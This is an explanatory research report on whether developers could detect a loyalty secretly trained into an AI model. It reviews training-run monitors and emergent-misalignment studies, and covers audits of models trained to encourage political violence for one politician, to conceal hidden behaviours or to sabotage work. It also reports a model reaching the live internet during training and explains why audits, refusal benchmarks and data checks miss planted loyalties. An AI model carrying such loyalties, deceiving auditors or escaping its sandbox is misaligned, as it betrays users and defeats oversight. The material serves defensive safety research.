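Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of August. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which search the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary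 is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity monitored.

The system has caught at least one real breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model found a way onto the live internet during training in September. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

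On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that approaches a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power rely on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and tests the training environment by having its strongest models try to break out of it.

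All this monitoring is directed at what a model does. An employee who edits a data file does nothing that it would record, and a model whose loyalty stays inactive during training gives it nothing to flag. Several of the other measures could hinder an insider, even where OpenAI introduced them for a different reason:

- OpenAI has reduced standing privileges (access rights that staff hold permanently, whether or not they need them at the time) and is improving its security logs.
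- It recommends that AI agents and people both review training datasets, and that developers keep transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, where nobody can alter them later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the purpose as reliable investigation and the prevention of accidental edits. The same kind of storage would suit records of who changed the training data.
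- It wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to write or grade training data for another model. If a developer discovered a planted loyalty, it would need the same list to find out which other models the tampered one had influenced.
- Several senior people should review the safety documentation, each with a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. One dishonest executive could then not approve a run alone. The honest reviewers would still need a reason to object, and documentation concerned with accidental misbehaviour might not give them one.

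In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it had invested in "insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including unreleased model weights. Guarding weights mainly suggests a concern with theft, although limiting access to the infrastructure would also make tampering harder. The accounts by Help Net Security and The Indian Express describe the threat as a misaligned agent, and neither mentions a malicious employee or a planted loyalty. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also does not include planted loyalties in its risk categories.

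For Anthropic and Google, the comparable evidence is older. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared provided for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities before deployment, during training and afterwards. A planted loyalty may not change a model's capabilities, so such evaluations could miss it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to make a case that identifies the main risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how it has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. A goal that an employee planted would be misaligned in this sense, but a developer could make a sound case about accidental misalignment without asking who had access to the data.

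The UK AI Security Institute is trying to establish common practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and offered to work with companies on technical standards, but did not seek to impose any.

Advice written specifically about planted loyalties calls for stricter controls on people. The forum page for *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers test for loyalty to particular principals in their internal audits and adopt "zero-trust governance" of the training pipeline, in which the system verifies every access request, whoever makes it. The recommendations expressly apply this to executives.

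## Can a model become misaligned and still refuse harmful requests?

Yes, a model can do both, at least in the laboratory. Training meant to remove refusals greatly lowers a model's score on a refusal benchmark. Training that makes a model deceptive or malicious affects the score much less predictably, and some models misaligned this way refused slightly more often than they did before the training.

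### Training meant to remove refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Seven kinds were malicious, and two used harmless data to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. It scored the results with StrongREJECT, a refusal benchmark that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

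For each model and method, software searched through 40 training configurations. The researchers reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some models looked very harmful but had lost most of their ability. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

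At least one tampering method pushed the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for every model, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after training on harmless data, so a threshold between the two averages would work fairly well for that model. Most honest customers' models would probably score below 0.35, because that average came from a search for the most damaging way to train on the harmless data. The same threshold would not suit every model, because Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

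The effect is also large in models that reason before they answer. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of removing refusals, training and editing the weights directly. It reports that training cut refusal rates by 62.3 per cent in ordinary instruction-tuned models and 45.3 per cent in reasoning models, while editing cut them by 74.4 and 29.3 per cent. The reasoning models had refused less to begin with, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

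Refusal benchmarks are clearly good at detecting tampering that weakens refusals, but TamperBench (Hossain et al.) can't show how well they would detect other kinds. It counts a model as successfully tampered with only if the model complies with more unsafe requests than before and keeps most of its abilities. This definition suits the paper's subject, the misuse of open models, but a model with a planted loyalty and intact refusals would count as untampered.

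Even when a model has lost refusals, detecting the loss depends on the choice of benchmark. When tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other safety tests tended to rise too, but the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71. The loss can also be mostly limited to one subject. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that learned to stop refusing on one subject and deteriorated on others as well. Further training largely repaired the other subjects, but refusals on the chosen subject stayed low. A benchmark with no questions on that subject would detect little of the remaining problem.

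### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a bad disposition that nobody trained for directly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

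The experiment had two controls. One used the same requests with secure code as the answers. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley's team suggested that a model can explain the teaching examples without assuming that the assistant means harm, whereas secretly adding flaws to a user's code suggests malice.

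The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment, gives a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing some results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Refusal benchmarks use harmful requests, whereas in tests like these the user may only mention being bored or wanting to make some money quickly, and the model brings up violence or fraud unprompted. A model could do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

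Schreiber and Goldstein found roughly this when they gave their versions of GPT-4o both kinds of test. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Alignment of answers to the eight questions | not reported | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Alignment when completing neutral sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
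| Choices in text-based games (Machiavelli) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

On the eight questions, 7.5 per cent of the insecure-code model's answers counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent of the secure-code model's. Each model gave about 800 answers, so the insecure-code model gave roughly 60 misaligned answers and the secure-code model one or two. That difference is far too large to be chance.

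Refusal rates differ by about one percentage point. StrongREJECT has a little over 300 requests, so the insecure-code model answered about three more of them than the others did. The standard error is also about one point, so chance could easily explain the difference.

A provider that blocked models with more than 8 per cent harmful answers would have released this one. Comparing its refusal score with the original GPT-4o's would not have exposed the problem either, because harmless training often moves that score by more than one point, as it did for the harmless GPT-4.1 models in Egler's audits.

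However, the GPT-4o model that Egler and colleagues trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 11.0 per cent of the time on a refusal benchmark. That is more than four standard errors above the rate for their harmless GPT-4o models, so the model had probably stopped refusing some harmful requests. The two teams used different benchmarks and ways of judging the answers, and neither reported repeated training runs for this comparison. Training on insecure code can leave refusals almost intact, but it may not always do so.

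### A model that never learned to refuse

If losing refusals and acquiring bad dispositions are separate changes, a model should also be able to comply with harmful requests without being broadly malicious. OpenAI had such a model for internal use, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI left examples of refusals out of its post-training and rewarded it for answering every request.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this helpful-only model on 44 questions like those Betley's team used. It gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, but only in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. That fault is alarming, but narrower than the general malice of the insecure-code models. Even so, a refusal benchmark would presumably rate it as far more dangerous than Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code model,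 which refused 98 per cent of harmful requests.

OpenAI then fine-tuned both the helpful-only model and the normal GPT-4o on wrong answers, including bad advice on subjects like health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so the normal model's refusal training gave it no noticeable protection.

Safety training did make a difference in another experiment. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. So a model can become misaligned and still refuse harmful requests, but misalignment and refusal are not fully independent.

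### Refusals and misbehaviour in eight open models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, ranging from insecure code to incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

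Because some misbehaviour was common before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much of the remaining room for it the training used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 per cent of its answers before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so Δ is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

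| Model | Change in refusal rate (points) | Δ, dangerous content | Δ, deception | Δ, average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 | 0.275 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.8 | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 | 0.083 | 0.587 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.8 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.6 | 0.088 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
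| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 | 0.032 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Three of the Gemma models refused more often after the training, even though they became more deceptive. A developer looking for a fall in refusals would have cleared all three. The clearest case is Gemma-4-31B, released in April 2026. It produced barely more dangerous content, but its deception score rose by more than two-fifths of the maximum possible increase. The deception items pressure a model to lie by denying something true. This is closer to what a covertly disloyal model might do than writing instructions for a crime.

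By contrast, Ministral-3-14B produced far more dangerous content after training, but its refusal rate fell by only 6.3 points. A benchmark that scored the content of its answers would have easily detected the change. The refusal rate appears to cover all eight kinds of test item, including factual questions that a model has no reason to refuse, which would dilute the drop. Some answers may also have changed from safe completions to harmful ones, which would not affect the refusal rate.

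Part of Ministral's result may reflect damage to the model. Its score on ability tests fell by almost 7 points, and the share of its answers that made sense fell by 23 points. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their figures don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

### What changes inside the model

OpenAI's researchers also looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, some of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, then tested those whose activity had increased most by turning them up or down.

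The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. The change in this one feature was enough to correctly classify every model in the study as aligned or misaligned.

The same feature responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's rules), especially those that give the model a character to play. This suggests that emergent misalignment does involve some of the mechanisms behind refusals. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found further signs of a connection in models that gave misaligned answers between 16.67 and 35.00 per cent of the time. Features for jailbreaks, manipulation and role-play had become more active,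 and features for refusing and for responding to a crisis had become less active, although most of the features that changed had no obvious link to safety.

A model with a weaker refusal feature may still refuse just as often. If its tendency to refuse an openly criminal request is much stronger than its tendency to comply, the tendency to refuse can weaken somewhat and the model will still refuse. This may be why Schreiber and Goldstein's model scored 98.1 per cent. It would also undermine the use of refusals to detect tampering, because tampering could disturb the safety training without changing any answer on the benchmark.

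Internal measurements might detect the disturbance before it shows in the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, while the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

OpenAI's researchers describe their study as a relatively easy case. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they compared models from before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning run, rather than a full post-training run.

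### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Concern about conditional misbehaviour predates research on emergent misalignment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that models deliberately trained to misbehave only under a certain condition could still do so after safety training. Betley's team adapted its insecure-code examples from that project.

More recent work shows that a trigger for misalignment can arise without anyone planning it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user bored on a fishing trip asked for ideas, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

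The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. The rate rose to 25.0 per cent when the questions included instructions to format the answer like code, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code. The 22.3 per cent figure is more worrying for a developer, because bad examples in real post-training would be a small part of mostly good data.

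Later training on good data removes most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. In OpenAI's study, 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce an insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Dubiński's team trained their models on up to 10,000 ordinary examples and then tested them with the code-like format. GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, while its rate on the standard questions was close to zero. This is much weaker evidence that misalignment survives than the mixed-data results. Neither set of results measures refusal, but both are reasons to distrust a clean result from any test that uses only ordinary prompts.

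Dubiński's team also re-examined the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behaved well on the standard questions, as the original study had found for its models. When the questions mentioned preparing material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Egler and colleagues were probably still right to count their teaching-code model as harmless, because it was based on GPT-4o, for which Dubiński's team found a rate of only 0.3 per cent.

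### From accidental villains to deliberate tampering

The researchers made these models to study how narrow training generalises, and none of the models served a particular person or group. Their misalignment is often obvious. People would soon notice a model that praises Nazis when asked about a dinner party, whereas an insider would want one that attracted no attention. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether a model with a quieter, deliberately planted loyalty would still refuse harmful requests.

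It is also unclear how well the results apply to the largest current models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. This suggests that large models are more susceptible. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and their two newest models changed least. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because LoRA could adjust only some parts of its unusual architecture.

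Hossain's team also ran preliminary tests of deliberately removing refusals from larger models. Harmful fine-tuning raised the StrongREJECT score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, about as high as for the small models or higher.

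## Could auditors find a secret loyalty that had been trained in?

In the most direct test so far, auditors who did not know whom a model served never found its loyalty. Auditors who knew the name sometimes got the model to reveal the loyalty, but most of their attempts failed. Lamerton and Roger, who reported the test in May 2026, trained a narrow loyalty into small open models and ran black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question a model and read its answers. Having another model read samples of the training data worked better than these audits.

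### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger used models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model family from Alibaba, and trained each to favour one real politician, whom the paper calls A. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user, even towards violence or sabotage. An ordinary supporter who asks how to help A gets lawful suggestions, such as joining a campaign group. An extremist who wants to help a different politician gets a refusal.

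To check that training had made the model loyal, the researchers used conversations written by Grok-4, which had not produced any of the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model behaved loyally at any point in each conversation.

| Model | Loyal when the condition is met | Not loyal when the user isn't extreme in A's favour | Not loyal when it is another politician | Divergence on ordinary chats |
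|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 nats |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 nats |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 nats |
| 7B, less selective | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 nats |

The model in the last row was trained without examples of when to hold back, as a comparison. It behaved loyally in 39 per cent of conversations with extremists who opposed A, so it had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about A in general. It also tended to be loyal to politicians who resembled A.

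Lamerton and Roger labelled 50 of the conversations by hand, and their labels matched the judge's on 45. The other five were all false positives by the judge, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower than the table shows.

### What 0.006 nats means

On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, all four models diverged from their originals by less than 0.006 nats per token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

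KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and Q(v) is the trained model's. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers averaged the result over many positions in the chats. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the two models give identical probabilities.

Suppose the original model is evenly split between two words, and the trained model prefers one of them by 55 to 45. The divergence is

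0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.45) ≈ 0.005 nats,

or about the figure for the less selective 7B model. Someone chatting with the two models would be unlikely to notice a difference of that size.

But an investigator can learn little about rare chats from an average over ordinary ones. If one token in 1,000 diverged by 2 nats and the rest didn't diverge, the average would be 0.002 nats, less than half of what Lamerton and Roger measured for their main 7B model. Their training also aimed to leave ordinary chats unchanged, so the low figure is mainly evidence that the training worked. An investigator therefore can't use a low divergence to rule out a secret loyalty. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities, so a high divergence wouldn't prove there was one.

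### How much the auditors knew

Lamerton and Roger tested auditors with five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behaviour |
| 3 | The condition as well | The politician and the behaviour |
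| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | The condition and the behaviour |
| 5 | The politician, the condition and the behaviour | Confirmation |

A developer with no specific suspicion would be at level 1 or 2. One that distrusted a particular executive might be at level 4. Lamerton and Roger consider level 5 unrealistic, because an auditor who knows that much has nothing left to discover.

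At each level, the researchers tried five methods with prepared prompts, which they call static audits. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. In two others, the auditor wrote the start of the model's answer, or of what looked like its private notes, and let the model continue. A fourth dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of text about an assistant's loyalty. In the fifth, the auditor wrote an opening message and the model then wrote both sides of the conversation. The researchers sampled three answers to each of a method's ten prompts, giving 30 answers for every combination of model, level and method.

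### What the questions revealed

The table shows the total number of answers across the five methods in which the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it. The last three rows show results for 7B models trained on poisoned examples that Lamerton and Roger had mixed with increasing numbers of ordinary chats.

| Model | Levels 1 to 3 (450 answers) | Level 4 (150 answers) | Level 5 (150 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
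| Each of the three originals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7B | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 7B, less selective | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 32B | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the 3,150 answers from the loyal models at levels 1 to 3 revealed the loyalty. A zero for any one combination is weak evidence, because with 30 answers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs up to 11 per cent. The zeros are stronger evidence together, although answers to the same ten prompts are not fully independent.

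Knowing the condition did not help at level 3, probably because most of these methods rely on asking the model to describe its loyalty. A model can learn to behave in a certain way and still not describe that behavior when asked. An auditor who knew the condition could instead pose as an extremist and see how the model responds, but would still have to guess which politician it was loyal to.

Once the auditor knew the name, the best result for any single method was 17 per cent (5 of 30 answers), from asking the 7B model directly. At level 5, the highest was 33 per cent, for the 32B model. But at level 4 the auditor detected the loyalty in each of the four main models at least five times in 150 attempts, and never in the original models.

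A real auditor at level 4 would find it harder to recognise a success than Lamerton and Roger did. They counted an answer only if it matched the loyalty they had planted, including the politician, the condition and the encouragement of harm. Models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions, and the researchers could reject these because they knew the real one. They report that only 67 per cent of the answers flagged by their automated judge were correct. (They give this as 71 out of 106, but their detailed table adds up to 103 confirmed detections, so the two counts may come from different rounds of testing.) But their strict definition also excluded partial clues, such as a model naming A without the right condition, that might have led a real auditor to investigate further.

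The results of direct questioning also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger reported that it never worked at levels 1 to 4, based on ten answers per combination. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* repeats that it never succeeded. In the later paper, it was the most successful method at level 4, with 13 detections in 120 answers from the four main models. At that rate, the earlier run of 40 failures would have been very unlikely, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

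### An automated auditor

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an auditing agent developed by Anthropic, because with a fixed list of questions they couldn't follow up on interesting answers. Petri plays a role in a conversation and adapts to what the model writes. A judge model then scores the transcript on measures such as concerning behaviour and facilitating terrorism. The researchers ran 20 audits for each model at each level, and also checked the transcripts by hand for the loyal behaviour.

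At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from the originals. The hand labels confirmed that the loyal behaviour did not appear at levels 1 to 3, so a more careful reader would not have found it there either.

At level 5, Petri played frustrated supporters of A who were willing to take extreme action. The 1.5B, 7B and 32B models behaved loyally in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of audits, and the less selective model in 70 per cent. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to A, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits (14 of 20), compared with 40 per cent (8 of 20) for the version trained to be loyal.

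This is probably because the small original model often helped with harmful requests anyway, especially when the user kept pressing. If the user wants to help A, that compliance looks like loyalty to A. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could therefore conclude that a clean model had a secret loyalty, even when testing under exactly the right condition.

Changing the politician's name is one way to separate the two explanations. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians, and three of Petri's four scores were higher for A. Their prepared prompts gave a similar result, with detections in nine of 50 answers (18 per cent) for A and two to four of 50 (4 to 8 per cent) for each of the others. The gap is suggestive but could be partly chance. In the Petri comparison at level 4, A did not stand out, because the loyalty rarely appeared for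 anyone.

In principle, an auditor could test every plausible politician and condition in this way. For example, testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 30 possible conditions, with 20 Petri audits for each combination, would take 30,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger expect that exhaustive searches would cost too much, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. The research agenda similarly recommends testing a prioritised set of beneficiaries in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls.

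### Would a refusal benchmark have noticed?

Lamerton and Roger do not report a refusal benchmark for any of their models, but their other results suggest that one would have shown little. The three main models almost always held back when their condition was not met, even when an extremist asked on behalf of another politician. A request for a scam message or a bomb recipe would not normally meet the condition either.

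A benchmark might by chance include one request that meets the condition. If it were one of 330 requests and the model complied with it 70 per cent of the time, the expected compliance rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, well below the standard error of 1.7 points in the earlier comparison of 4 and 6 per cent. A single blunt request also might not activate the loyalty. Many benchmarks send isolated requests, whereas Lamerton and Roger tested for the loyalty in conversations where the user became more extreme over many turns, and counted a conversation as loyal if any answer in it was.

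The training may even have made the models safer by ordinary standards. In the earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger found that the loyal 7B and 32B models usually received more benign Petri scores than the originals. They suggest that this came from training examples in which the model refused, since the less selective model did not show the same pattern. The scores are based on only five audits per combination and measure more than refusals. If the effect is real, a developer comparing refusals before and after the tampering would see an improvement.

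A careless insider would be easier to catch. The less selective model behaved loyally in 19 per cent of conversations with extremists who supported other politicians, and in 5 per cent of conversations with users who held no extreme view. Testing whether it refuses requests about political violence might well expose it.

Refusal tests are also more likely to detect this loyalty than most others, because acting on it means helping with something the model should refuse. The level 5 audits were in effect refusal tests under the activation condition, yet the original 1.5B model failed more of them than its loyal version did. A model that slants freight bids towards the shipping owner does so while answering requests it has no reason to refuse, so refusal tests would miss its loyalty even when it is active.

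### Reading the training data

For the data check, Lamerton and Roger used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It read 100 random conversations from each training mixture and rated how concerning each would be as training data on a scale from 1 to 5. It was given no hint that anyone had planted a loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 |
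|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3 |

The counts are so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 92 per cent for 5 out of 7, and from about 6 to 79 per cent for 1 out of 3. Lamerton and Roger still consider the check effective, because the example it found in the most diluted mixture openly encouraged political violence. A developer has no innocent reason to train a model on that, so finding one such example would justify an investigation.

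The percentages could have fallen even if the monitor remained just as good at recognising poisoned conversations, because it gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample while the number of poisoned ones fell from about 12 to 3. In the most diluted mixture, the two false alarms contained sexually explicit or similar material from WildChat.

Dilution did not remove the loyalty, which was active in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of suitable conversations after training on the three mixtures, with no clear trend. On ordinary chats, the diluted models diverged from the original by 0.020 to 0.024 nats, about five times as much as the main 7B model did, yet the prepared questions exposed them less often. The researchers diluted the poison by adding harmless data, so the model still saw about the same number of poisoned examples. The results therefore don't show whether a few hundred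 examples would be enough to train in the loyalty.

A few hundred examples might not be enough to train in a secret loyalty, as a comparison with a standard backdoor suggests. The same 7B model learned from fewer than 900 examples to produce one fixed sentence every time it saw one fixed phrase. The loyalty needed tens of thousands of examples to become active about 70 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, but they tried only one kind of loyalty, and an attacker with better data might need fewer examples.

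If an insider needed only 250 poisoned examples in a million, as in the earlier example, this monitor would produce mostly false alarms. In this study, it caught about two-fifths of the poisoned examples and flagged about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. At roughly those rates, it would flag about 100 poisoned examples and 20,000 harmless ones. A developer's own training data is probably cleaner than WildChat, which would reduce the false alarms.

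The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, but examples planting a loyalty to the shipping owner could each look like reasonable advice. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might evade this check altogether.

### Limits of the experiment

The models are old and small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Lamerton and Roger found that the 1.5B and 7B models often gave harmful answers too broadly for a reader to attribute them to A with confidence. The 32B model's behaviour was easier to attribute. A larger model might hide the loyalty better, but it might also apply it in more situations, giving an auditor more chances to see it.

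The loyalty was weaker in unfamiliar conversations. It was active about 70 per cent of the time in conversations written by Grok-4, but only 40 to 50 per cent of the time when Petri audited the main models at level 5. For the three diluted models, the figures were 0, 15 and 0 per cent. This helps explain why the audits found so little, but it also means the attack was less reliable than the 70 per cent figure implies. A loyalty that worked more consistently might be more useful to an attacker, but it would also be more likely to be discovered.

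The experiment also covers only one narrow loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger added to a finished model instead of hiding it in a developer's full post-training. A broader loyalty might affect many ordinary conversations, with no specific trigger for an auditor to find. The bias in each answer could then be so slight that the auditor would have to compare hundreds of answers to see whom they favoured.

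### Other models with planted behaviour

Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first of their kind, although an earlier collection included models with a planted loyalty. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

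An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model without being told the behaviour, then made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was correct in 35.5 per cent of audits. With the best of the additional tools, the rate was 58.0 per cent. These averages cover all 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattering every user, are visible in ordinary answers. A correct guess also counted without a confession from the model. The agent's success is therefore compatible with the zeros in Lamerton and Roger's study.

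One of the 14 behaviours is closer to a narrow loyalty. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 audits of another. The models kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to what triggers the behaviour.

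In one of the five methods, Lamerton and Roger's models also wrote users' messages, but these revealed nothing until the auditor knew the politician. Lamerton and Roger used ten prepared openings, while the AuditBench tool generated up to 100 varied ones at a time, so a wider search might have done better. It might also have failed, since on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than about two percentage points, and most lowered it.

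Audits can work well on a model that doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who did not know which was which classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 Petri transcripts per model. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

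Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence of the other two, but it did not show in the averages because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A developer looking for a loyalty should probably do the same, but this helps only if the audit has triggered the behaviour at least once. The researcher also knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic, whereas an auditor looking for a loyalty may not know whom it benefits.

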